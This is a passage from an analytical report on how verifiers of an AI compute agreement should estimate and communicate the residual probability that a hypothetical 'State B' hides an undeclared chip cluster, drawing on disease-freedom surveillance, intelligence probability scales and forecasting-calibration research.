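Of the 18 percentage points, 14 come from the possibility that the method does not work, so perfecting it for the cases where it does work would only lower the miss rate from 18% to 14%. The verifier would gain much more by finding out whether the 20% worry is justified, perhaps by interviewing people who build underground facilities or by running the kind of hiding exercise described above. Analysts should be wary of a very high detection probability that comes from test data alone, because the tests measure how often the method misses when it is working as intended and provide little evidence about whether it is.

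Repeating the search doesn't necessarily help either. If each search were independent and had an 18% chance of missing the cluster, two searches would both miss it only about 3% of the time. But if State B has hidden its cluster so well that satellites will miss it every time, the tenth search is no more informative than the first. The senators who studied New START were right that a longer run of clean inspections is more reassuring, but only if each new inspection could catch something the earlier ones missed.

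Using different methods is usually better than repeating one. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a building may look ordinary from above but draw an unusual amount of power, and that the reverse can also happen. They treat the two methods as independent. On that assumption, if satellites find 60% of hidden clusters and power records find 50%, the two together would miss 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

However, a state that hides carefully from one method is likely to hide carefully from the other. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a state could fairly easily avoid power monitoring by generating electricity off the grid. Suppose half of the states that might hide a cluster are careless, and each method catches 90% of their clusters. The other half are careful, so satellites catch 30% of theirs and power records catch 10%. On average, satellites still find 60% and power records 50%. But the two methods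 together now find only 68%, because they mostly catch the same careless states. The verifier should therefore ask how one competent plan of concealment would affect all of its methods at once. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding methods for detecting underground construction. These would add more to a combined search than their individual success rates suggest, because they target sites that satellites would miss.

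### How vets certify that a disease is absent

Animal-health authorities have a similar problem and commonly quantify the uncertainty. A country that exports pigs may have to show its trading partners that its herds are free of a disease. It cannot test every pig, and no test is perfect.

The usual starting point is a *design prevalence*, the lowest level of infection that the survey is meant to detect. Suppose it is 1%, and the test detects 90% of infected animals. If 1% of pigs were infected, a randomly chosen pig would have a 0.9% chance of testing positive, and a survey of 332 pigs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one positive. If all 332 results are negative, the certificate can state that the disease, if present, probably affects fewer than 1% of pigs, but not that every pig in the country is free of it.

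Real surveillance is messier than a random survey because farmers report sick animals, slaughterhouses inspect carcasses, and vets visit some farms more than others. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007) set out a way to combine such sources in *Demonstrating Freedom from Disease Using Multiple Complex Data Sources*. For each source, the analyst draws a tree of the events that must happen before an infected animal is detected. For example, an animal on a certain type of farm must fall visibly ill, be seen by a farmer who calls a vet, and test positive. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch and adds the results to get the chance that the source would have detected the disease if it were present at the design prevalence. The analyst then combines the sources and applies the formula above to get the probability that the country is disease-free.

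The method also accounts for time by adding the chance that the disease has since entered the country to each year's residual probability, and using the result as the next year's prior. For State B, a prior of 10% and a detection probability of 0.6 leave 4.3% after a clean search in the first year. If there is a 3% chance each year that State B builds a new hidden cluster, the second year starts at about 7.1%, and another clean search lowers it to 3.0%. After many clean years the residual settles at about 2%, where each year's new risk offsets the reduction from that year's search. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a cluster missed in earlier years is as likely to be found as a new one. To get below 2%, the verifier would have to improve the search or make new clusters harder to build, for instance by tracking new chips.

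The approach is very useful to a verifier in State B because analysts must state a minimum size in advance, show how each source contributes and explain how quickly an old result goes stale. State B's limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents can play much the same role as the design prevalence.

But an infection at a prevalence of 1% is present in many animals, so a modest random sample will probably include an infected one, whereas State B may have a single hidden cluster. If 2,000 buildings could hold it, visiting 332 of them at random and recognising the cluster 90% of the time gives a detection probability of only 15%. The verifier therefore has to narrow down the buildings first, and its result depends on how well it does so.

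The other difference is that State B, unlike a virus, can study the verifier's methods and put its cluster where they work worst. A vet can estimate the probabilities in the tree from past outbreaks, but the verifier has no comparable record of hidden AI clusters, and any record it did build up would change how the next state hides one. The verifier can therefore use the same arithmetic as the vet, but with less reliable inputs.

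### Who should supply the prior?

Every residual probability above depends on the choice of prior. For a cluster just over 10,000, changing the prior from 1% to 30% raised the residual probability from 0.4% to 14.6%. People disagree about who should choose the prior.

One answer comes from forensic science. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (2015), in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*, advises experts to report how much more probable their findings are under one account of events than under another, and not to say how probable either account is. An expert who has compared fibres from a coat with fibres from a crime scene hasn't heard the other evidence, such as alibi testimony, and it is the court's job to combine it all. A verifier following this advice would write: "Our search was 2.5 times more likely to find nothing if State B has no hidden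 cluster than if it has one just over 10,000 H100-equivalents."

This approach has obvious advantages for an international inspectorate. Publishing a prior of 30% for State B would amount to accusing it of probable bad faith before the search began, and State B could reasonably ask why its neighbour got 5%. The approach also lets governments disagree about State B's character while accepting the same account of the search. DeSutter's disagreement with the senators over New START was partly of this kind. It also helps prevent double counting. If an inspectorate uses a smuggling report to raise its prior, and a minister who has read the same report then raises the inspectorate's answer, the report has been counted twice.

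There is also no settled expert view that an inspectorate could adopt. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has published a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. In *Plan A*, a post suggesting further research, the team says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it is still substantially uncertain about them. Governments that distrust one another are unlikely to agree if a small group with a shared approach cannot.

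Much of the relevant evidence concerns a slightly different question. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggling has left no public trace. This shows that State B could probably obtain the chips, but not that it would hide them from inspectors, because evading another country's export controls is different from breaking an agreement that one's own government has signed.

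It can help to split the prior in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that State B would try to hide a cluster and a 50% chance that it would manage to build one if it tried. The prior is then 10%. Most published work is about the second number. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's post, a commenter quotes the project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median given in the same discussion is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures estimate what China could do if it tried, not how likely it is to try. They already account for the chance of being caught while diverting the chips, though a reply in the discussion says that the 1.5 million does not account for later detection. An analyst who used them for State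 B would have to check which part of the search they covered.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the same project's scenario, reports an estimate that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. This figure is a share of chips, and it can't be read as the probability of detecting a hidden cluster, which would give a likelihood ratio of 67, because the chips in a hidden cluster are not a random sample. The missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, and a state hiding chips would try to make sure that its own were among them.

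Even with such ambiguous evidence, a verifier is often better able than the minister to supply a prior. A court hears all the evidence in a case over days or weeks, while a minister may spend five minutes on State B. The intelligence analysts know its procurement record, its past conduct and what its officials say in private. If they report only a likelihood ratio, they leave out the prior, which they are best placed to judge. Many readers will also misread "ten times more likely to find nothing if there is no cluster" as "ten to one that there is no cluster", which is only right if the odds were even before the search.

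The likelihood ratio also depends on judgments about State B. When a search covers several cluster sizes, the ratio depends on which sizes State B would be likely to choose. In the earlier example, where a large cluster accounted for a fifth of the prior, the ratio for any forbidden cluster is 2.9. If large clusters accounted for half of the prior, the same search would have a ratio of 4. The ratio depends too on how hard State B would try to hide a cluster, because that affects the detection probability for each size. An inspectorate should state these judgments even if it reports only the strength of its evidence.

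Users of the animal-health method often avoid arguing over the prior by starting from 50% when they have no better estimate, so that the result reflects the surveillance rather than anyone's opinion of the country. For State B, though, a 50% prior and a detection probability of 0.6 would give a residual probability of 29%. Newspapers would probably report this as a 29% chance that State B was cheating, however carefully the verifier explained the convention.

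An inspectorate should report the detection probability and likelihood ratio for each size, but leave out its own prior. A national intelligence service should give its government a final probability, along with the prior and likelihood ratio used to calculate it, so that a minister who is more or less suspicious of State B than the service is can adjust the result.

An inspectorate can still make its evidence usable by starting from the risk a government will accept and working back to the highest prior at which the clean search is enough. Suppose a government would tolerate a 5% chance of a hidden cluster. Its prior must then have been below about 34% for clusters of 100,000, about 12% for clusters just over 10,000, and about 5.5% for clusters of 1,000. A minister who could not say whether the prior is 6% or 9% may still be sure that it is below 12%. If the prior is close to 12%, the government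 has a reason to pay for a better search before relying on this one.

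## Choosing words or numbers for likelihood

If the verifier estimates a 4% chance of a hidden cluster in State B, it can give the minister that number or a phrase such as "very unlikely". American intelligence analysts have argued about this choice since 1951, when people who had agreed on a phrase turned out to mean different things by it.

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the government's most important intelligence assessments. He said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent recounts the exchange in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

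Kent then asked the other board members what likelihood they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. The board had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on what it meant, and Kent began to wonder whether the same was true of its earlier estimates.

### Kent's table and its critics

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to give phrases about likelihood fixed meanings. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but soon decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. They then started with the odds instead and settled on five phrases to express them.

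| Phrase | Chance that the event happens |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The table has no phrase for 15%, which is roughly the residual probability of a cluster just over 10,000 H100-equivalents in State B if the prior is 30%. Kent also noticed a problem that affects many negative findings. A 30% chance of something dangerous deserves attention, but an analyst who follows the table must call it "improbable" or "unlikely", which will probably sound more dismissive than the analyst intends. Kent thought a few more words would solve this.

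Kent had a separate rule for "possible". Analysts should keep it for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and should never strengthen or weaken it with an adjective. A verifier could follow this rule for a method of concealment it knows almost nothing about. But he warned that readers who meet too many trivial "possibles" will stop noticing the important ones.

Specialists elsewhere in intelligence were already using the same words differently. According to Kent, interpreters of aerial photographs would call a site a "possible" airfield, for example, if that was more likely than the other uses they had considered. In Kent's vocabulary this was close to "probable". If the analysts who study satellite images of State B use "possible" in a similar way, a minister who reads about "one possible data center" could mistake a strong lead for a weak one.

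Some of Kent's colleagues liked the table, but others ignored it or laughed at it. The most serious resistance came from people he called the "poets", who thought a writer on such uncertain subjects could convey only a general impression. They wanted to keep phrases like "may well", which suggest odds without stating any. Kent thought this was a way of avoiding a judgment, but he conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it.

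Kent gave up on printing the table in every estimate. It would have been hard to enforce anyway, because no one would have told the Director of Central Intelligence that a phrase he had written on a draft broke the rules.

### The Pentagon tries percentages

In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) started putting percentages in some of its reports. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) takes its title from a complaint by Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May. Wilson wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages when weather forecasters could. Robert Ellsworth, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, had also been complaining about vague phrases such as "it is believed".

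The analysts gave the probability that a judgment was right, such as 30% or 90%, and added a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. At the end of the trial, DIA surveyed 750 readers and got 128 replies. Most of those who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July 1976, DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to every major judgment in one of its main series of reports.

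The survey is weak evidence that numbers are better. Only about one reader in six responded, and those who liked the trial may have been more likely to reply. Many respondents also said that the percentages increased their confidence in DIA's judgments, which is good only if that confidence was warranted. Nobody appears to have checked whether events that DIA called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time.

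The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably for about two more years. Marchio found no definitive explanation in the archives for why it ended, but he thinks that among the main reasons was the departure of its sponsors, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. An April 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little demand for numbers, even though people admitted that words like "probably" did not mean the same thing to everyone. Several analysts in the trial worried that percentages made a hunch look more exact than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote reports for DIA in those years, thought the percentages did not always work well. He blamed poor training in some cases, and the failure to track which judgments turned out to be right.

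### Three scales in use today

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies, set the current American scale in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts to use one of two sets of terms.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
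| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

ICD 203 strongly encourages analysts not to mix its two sets of likelihood terms. If they do, they must add a note that the corresponding terms mean the same thing, since a reader might otherwise think "remote" is less likely than "almost no chance". The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It does not make clear whether they may give a percentage without one of the terms.

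These terms still appear to be in force. The amendments that ODNI summarises at the front of the directive concern annual training and complaints about biased analysis, not likelihood. ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203 in April 2026, under a notice that intelligence policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". ODNI does not appear to have issued a replacement by October 2026.

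British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which according to the UK Government began in Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s. In UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), the ranges are:

| Probability | Term |
|---|---|
| Above 0% to about 5% | Remote chance |
| About 10% to 20% | Highly unlikely |
| About 25% to 35% | Unlikely |
| About 40% to just under 50% | Realistic possibility |
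| About 55% to 75% | Likely or probable |
| About 80% to 90% | Highly likely |
| About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain |

The Yardstick has gaps between its ranges, so a probability of 7% has no term and the analyst has to decide whether it is closer to 5% or 10%. In ICD 203, adjacent ranges share a boundary, so 5% could be either "almost no chance" or "very unlikely". The Yardstick also includes "realistic possibility", which breaks Kent's rule about adjectives, though readers can look up what it means. Under the UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, British analysts who use other wording for probability should explain it.

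The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, defines its likelihood terms with overlapping ranges. "Unlikely" covers 0 to 33%, "very unlikely" covers 0 to 10%, "extremely unlikely" covers 0 to 5%, and "exceptionally unlikely" covers 0 to 1%. The terms for likely events mirror these, from "likely" (66 to 100%) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100%), and "about as likely as not" covers the middle. An event with a probability of 0.1% is therefore "unlikely" as well as "exceptionally unlikely". Authors have to choose the narrowest term their evidence supports, or readers will learn less than they could.

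### What happens to State B's numbers

The next table expresses six of State B's residual probabilities on each scale. All six come from the same search but are calculated with different priors and cluster sizes.

| Residual probability | ICD 203 | British Yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 0.9% | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
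| 1.1% | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Extremely unlikely |
| 4.1% | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Extremely unlikely |
| 14.6% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| 27.8% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

ICD 203 has no term for probabilities below 1%, so an American analyst would probably describe a residual probability of 0.1% or 0.9% as "remote". A British analyst would use "remote chance" for both, and also for 4.1%, which is about forty times as high as 0.1%. The IPCC's scale does have a term for probabilities below 1%, but it covers both 0.1% and 0.9%.

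Most ministers would treat a 0.1% chance and a 0.9% chance as close to zero, but the difference matters more when an agreement has many members. Suppose it has fifty, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of hiding a cluster. The chance that at least one member is hiding a cluster is then about 5%. If each has a 0.9% chance, that figure rises to about 36%. In both cases, separate reports on the fifty members could all describe the risk as "remote".

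Phrases can also hide the effect of a search. Suppose a minister initially thinks there is a 44% chance that State B has a hidden cluster of just over 10,000 H100-equivalents. The clean search, with its likelihood ratio of 2.5, cuts this to 24%. Both probabilities are "unlikely" under ICD 203, so someone who reads only the phrases will think that the verifier's year of work changed nothing.

The loss can be just as large when the verifier states its detection probability in words. Under ICD 203, "our search would very likely have found a cluster" could mean a detection probability from 80% to 95%. At 80%, the likelihood ratio is 5, and a prior of 30% falls to 7.9%. At 95%, the ratio is 20, and the same prior falls to 2.1%. An inspectorate that follows the advice to leave out its prior will depend heavily on its detection probability, so it has especially good reason to state that probability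 as a number.

This happens because the bands near 0% and 100% are narrow in percentage points but wide in odds. The odds of an event grow by a factor of more than five from the bottom to the top of "almost no chance", compared with only 1.5 for "roughly even chance". ICD 203 is therefore least informative for the low probabilities that a good negative finding should produce.

### Do numbers claim too much?

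The usual argument for words is that numbers suggest more precision than analysts have. The UK Government prefers words for this reason, since most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. A verifier could partly answer this objection by giving a range. For example, "between 2% and 7%" is wider than the range ICD 203 assigns to "almost no chance", so it expresses more uncertainty than the phrase does.

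Analysts may not be able to make such fine distinctions. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

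The forecasters gave percentages, and the researchers rounded each one to the midpoint of its verbal band. With ICD 203's bands, forecasts of 6% and 19% both became 12.5%. Rounding would have done no harm if the forecasters' finer distinctions had been meaningless, and it might even have helped by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60%, for example, scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. The table shows how much rounding worsened the average score.

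| Forecasters | ICD 203's seven bands | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The three bands imitate reports that give only low, moderate or high confidence. The two bands imitate phrases like "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentages are so large partly because their original scores were very good, so even a small extra error is proportionally large.

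The results count against very vague language more than against ICD 203. Rounding forecasts to its seven bands consistently made them less accurate, so the extra detail was not just noise, but for most forecasters the loss was under 1%. The case for numbers is stronger if the analysts are very good or if readers don't take each phrase to mean the midpoint of its band. The test assumed that readers do, but experiments suggest that many don't.

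Negative findings usually involve low probabilities, and the evidence on whether precise estimates help there is mixed. In a separate test, Friedman and colleagues used seven equal bands, the lowest covering 0 to 14%. Rounding superforecasters' estimates in that band to its midpoint made their score 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, it made the average score 3.4% worse but the median score slightly better, so on a typical question, an ordinary forecaster's distinction between 2% and 8% added nothing useful. Rounding these low forecasts also improved the average score under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

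A verifier that reports 0.9% implicitly claims to judge small risks much better than an ordinary forecaster. That claim may be justified if the number comes from a calculation with well-tested inputs. But if the prior and the detection probability are both guesses, 0.9% can fairly be criticized as falsely precise, and "below 1%" would be more honest.

Vague words can do serious damage too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. Friedman and colleagues recount that, in their written report to President Kennedy, the Chiefs said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

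### How good are the numbers that officials give?

Even when finer distinctions carry information, the numbers can be systematically too high or too low. Analysts are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. They are overconfident if their probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%, and underconfident if they are too close to 50%.

Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a test of 1,894 national security officials, both military and civilian, from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending four military colleges. Each estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most of the statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

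The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they thought were 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. About 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment.

Errors of this size would badly distort the result of the formula for State B. Suppose analysts say their search had a 90% chance of finding a very large cluster, but the true figure is 57%. The likelihood ratio is then 2.3 instead of 10, and a prior of 30% falls to about 16% instead of 4%.

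However, the officials answered a survey quickly, without researching the questions or debating them with colleagues. The study measures their intuitions, and a verifier that spends a year on State B should do better. But intuitions probably matter most for inputs that nobody can measure, such as how hard State B would try to hide.

Officials in the study who answered with phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain" were also about as overconfident as those who gave numbers, which suggests that using words doesn't protect analysts from overconfidence. An analyst who wrongly thinks a hidden cluster is very improbable will still mislead the minister by writing "remote" instead of 3%, and the mistake will be harder to see. Two minutes of training made the officials significantly less overconfident.

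Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts from finished intelligence reports that 15 Canadian analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of the reports, and outside experts judged what had happened. 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, while always answering 50% would score 0.25.

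These analysts were underconfident, especially about difficult and important questions. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts and found that the 2,013 it could code were also well calibrated but underconfident.

Mandel and Barnes think analysts may be cautious because they have to defend their work to managers and sceptical readers. Managers also reviewed the forecasts, and colleagues often contributed to them, which may explain much of the difference from the survey of officials. But the analysts and officials answered different questions, so it is hard to be sure. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) raised a similar worry about "apple-orange comparisons" between the Canadian analysts and the experts in earlier research, who had done much worse.

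The Canadian study can't show whether analysts can tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk, because their scale had no values between 0 and 10%. Those missing values may have mattered, because the formula that best fitted all the forecasts when correcting for the analysts' underconfidence would turn 10% into about 0.8%, and the nearest value on their scale was zero.

### Why a good forecasting record may not carry over

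All the judgments in these studies had answers that somebody could check, just as anyone can check after an election whether an analyst was right that the president would lose. A verifier's report that State B probably has no hidden cluster is harder to check. If nothing turns up for ten years, the verifier may have been right, or State B may have hidden the cluster well.

The errors that come to light can give a misleading impression of how many remain hidden. Suppose a verifier issues 100 negative findings and gives each a residual probability of 5%. If it is well calibrated, about five of the countries have a hidden cluster. But if only one of those clusters comes to light, the verifier will seem far too cautious. If there are twenty hidden clusters and five come to light, the verifier will seem perfectly calibrated even though it underestimated the risk by a factor of four.

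Very low probabilities would be difficult to check even if every hidden cluster were eventually discovered. By the rule of three, a verifier would need about 300 negative findings with no errors to show that its error rate was below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it was below 0.1%. At one finding a year for each of 200 countries, reaching 3,000 would take fifteen years. The findings would also have to be independent, which is unlikely if several countries learn the same way of defeating the search.

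The Canadian study excluded the judgments that most resemble negative findings. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgments, about a quarter of which explained past or current events. They removed these, along with conditional forecasts, forecasts too vague to be given a number, and forecasts with unclear outcomes, which left 39% of the original set. These exclusions were sensible for a study of forecasting, but they mean its good results come from the questions with the clearest answers.

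Analysts may be better at judging present facts than future events. Friedman and colleagues expect this because a forecaster has to deal with both incomplete information about the present and how things might change, but they acknowledge that they have no data to test it. The officials in Friedman's later survey were about as overconfident on current facts as on forecasts. In both cases, no one was trying to hide the answer from the people being tested, as State B would be.

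*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American National Intelligence Estimates. He found that the judgments were quite overconfident at first but became more accurate over time. This suggests that analysts can improve even on subjects where governments keep secrets, although 199 judgments are too few for us to learn much about risks of 1% or less.

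A verifier can get some feedback by also making forecasts that will have clear answers. It might give a 30% chance that State B will open its two closed military bases within a year, and a 5% chance that inspectors will find undeclared chips if it does. A bad record on such forecasts would be a reason to doubt the verifier's judgments about hidden clusters, though a good record would not prove them right. Few verifiers are likely to have such a record now, since Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are.

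### Using both in the report on State B

The verifier doesn't have to choose between words and numbers. An American intelligence service with a prior of 10% and a detection probability between 30% and 80% could write:

> There is almost no chance that State B has an undeclared cluster of just over 10,000 H100-equivalents. We put the probability at about 4%, and it could reasonably be anywhere from 2% to 7%.

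ICD 203 requires this phrase for 4%, but on its own it sounds too reassuring for a risk of one in twenty-five. Adding the number corrects this and shows that the upper end of the range extends into "very unlikely".

The verifier should write "about 4%" even if its calculation gives 4.3%, because the inputs are too uncertain to justify the extra digit. For a residual probability under 1%, it should normally write "below 1%" and give a more exact figure only if it has good evidence for both the prior and the detection probability. If it cannot estimate the probability at all, it should say so instead of choosing a phrase that implies a range.

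It should also keep the unrounded number on file, with the date and the inputs. If somebody finds a cluster in State B five years later, the analysts can then see whether they had put the risk at 0.4% or 4%, and which of their assumptions was wrong.

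## How policymakers and other readers interpret probability phrases and numbers

The draft sentence about State B gives the minister a phrase, "almost no chance", and a number, "about 4%". Whether the sentence works depends on how the minister interprets each. Kennedy's misreading of "a fair chance" had serious consequences, and such misreadings are common. Psychologists have asked thousands of people what such phrases mean to them, and the answers vary widely.

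### How much readings of one phrase vary

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. The volunteers estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values they thought possible. Some saw only the sentences, some could also click a button to see the IPCC's definitions of the probability phrases, and the rest saw a percentage range beside each phrase.

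The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%. Volunteers who saw no range in the text gave the phrase a median estimate of 33%, the same as for plain "unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%, although the IPCC uses it to mean above 90%.

That kind of error would matter in State B. Suppose the verifier writes that its search would "very likely" have found a very large cluster, and means 90%. With a prior of 30%, the residual probability is 4.1%. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 70% would get 11.4%.

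The median of 33% may overstate the problem. The researchers had reworded one of the three sentences containing "very unlikely" into a double negative, saying that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. A reader who answered 5% for the other two sentences but misread this one and answered 95% would average 35%.

Other studies have produced lower figures. Mosteller and Youtz (1990) pooled 20 earlier studies, and *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports the pooled averages for several phrases. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested 924 members of the public in an experiment like the Illinois one, using sentences from American intelligence reports and ICD 203's definitions.

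| Who gave the estimates | "Unlikely" | "Very unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the 20 pooled studies | 16% | 8% |
| Illinois volunteers, no range in the text | 33% | 33% |
| Illinois volunteers, range in the text | 24% | 17% |
| Members of the public, phrase in an intelligence sentence | 29% | Not given |
| Members of the public, phrase on its own | 22% | Not given |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the Illinois figures are medians and the others are averages. But they show that the same word can suggest 16% in one setting and twice that in another, so no single correction would recover what the writer meant from what readers understood.

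Readers also disagree with each other, most of all about the phrases needed to express negative findings. Among Wintle's participants, the standard deviation of estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

The problem also occurs in languages other than English. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the climate experiment with 25 samples in 24 countries. They collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, according to Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. In every sample, people took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

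Readers can greatly overestimate small risks that are described in words. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of medical studies, reports that people interpreted "rare" as a 10% chance on average. European drug leaflets use the word for side effects that affect no more than one patient in 1,000. If readers treat "remote" in a similar way, a verifier that uses it to mean 0.1% could lead them to assume a risk many times higher.

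### A table of definitions, or a range in the sentence

ICD 203 and the IPCC both define their probability phrases in a table. To test whether this helps, Wintle and colleagues gave readers the percentages in different ways and measured how much each reader's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and ICD 203 defines it as 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

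| Where readers could see the percentages | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

The table did little good, partly because most people did not use it. Only 47% of those who had the link ever clicked it, and those who did clicked it for an average of two sentences out of eight. Participants in the worldwide climate study clicked their link only about one time in eight. Busy policymakers are unlikely to check such a table more often than volunteers in an experiment.

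The overlap score is arguably too harsh. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 8–12% is entirely within ICD 203's range but scores only 27%, because the reader's range is narrower. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data with a more lenient score and stricter rules for excluding answers, and the pattern stayed much the same.

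Printing the range beside the phrase also helped in the climate studies, though less. In Illinois, it cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. In the worldwide study, the share of estimates that matched the definitions rose from 27% to 40%, as Wintle and colleagues report, and readers of different languages interpreted the phrases more similarly. This is useful for an international inspectorate whose members will read its findings in translation.

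Many readers nevertheless gave estimates that contradicted a range they had been shown. The Illinois volunteers who saw "very unlikely" with its range still gave a median estimate of 17%, above the IPCC's limit of 10%. The IPCC's definitions may have added to the confusion, because its ranges overlap and it writes them with a single bound, such as "<33%". Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers came closer to the intended meaning when they saw "0–33%" instead. A verifier reporting a risk "below 1%" might therefore be understood more accurately if it wrote "between 0 and 1%", although that experiment did not test such low values.

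Readers do respond to the width of the range. Some of the Illinois volunteers saw a five-point range for "very unlikely" instead of the IPCC's ten-point one. The gap between their own lowest and highest values averaged 12 points, compared with 20 for those who saw the wider range. The verifier in State B should therefore print its own range of 2% to 7%, not the 1% to 5% that ICD 203 assigns to "almost no chance".

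Another way to reduce misreading is to redefine the phrases to match how people already understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017) and found that people understood the resulting definitions better than those of the IPCC or of American and British intelligence. In one test that Budescu describes, about 40% of Australian and British readers' interpretations fitted definitions derived from Americans' usage, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions.

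For negative findings, however, this would lose more than it gains. People naturally use "very unlikely" for a wider and less extreme range than the IPCC does. Definitions based on their usage would make it even harder to tell whether a risk is 1% or 10%, and a good search should leave the probability in that part of the scale. Wintle and colleagues suggest that organisations that deal with rare events do the opposite and reserve certain words for very narrow ranges, such as 0–1%. Readers would then have to learn what those words mean, so the text would still need to include the number.

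### Do officials and analysts read differently?

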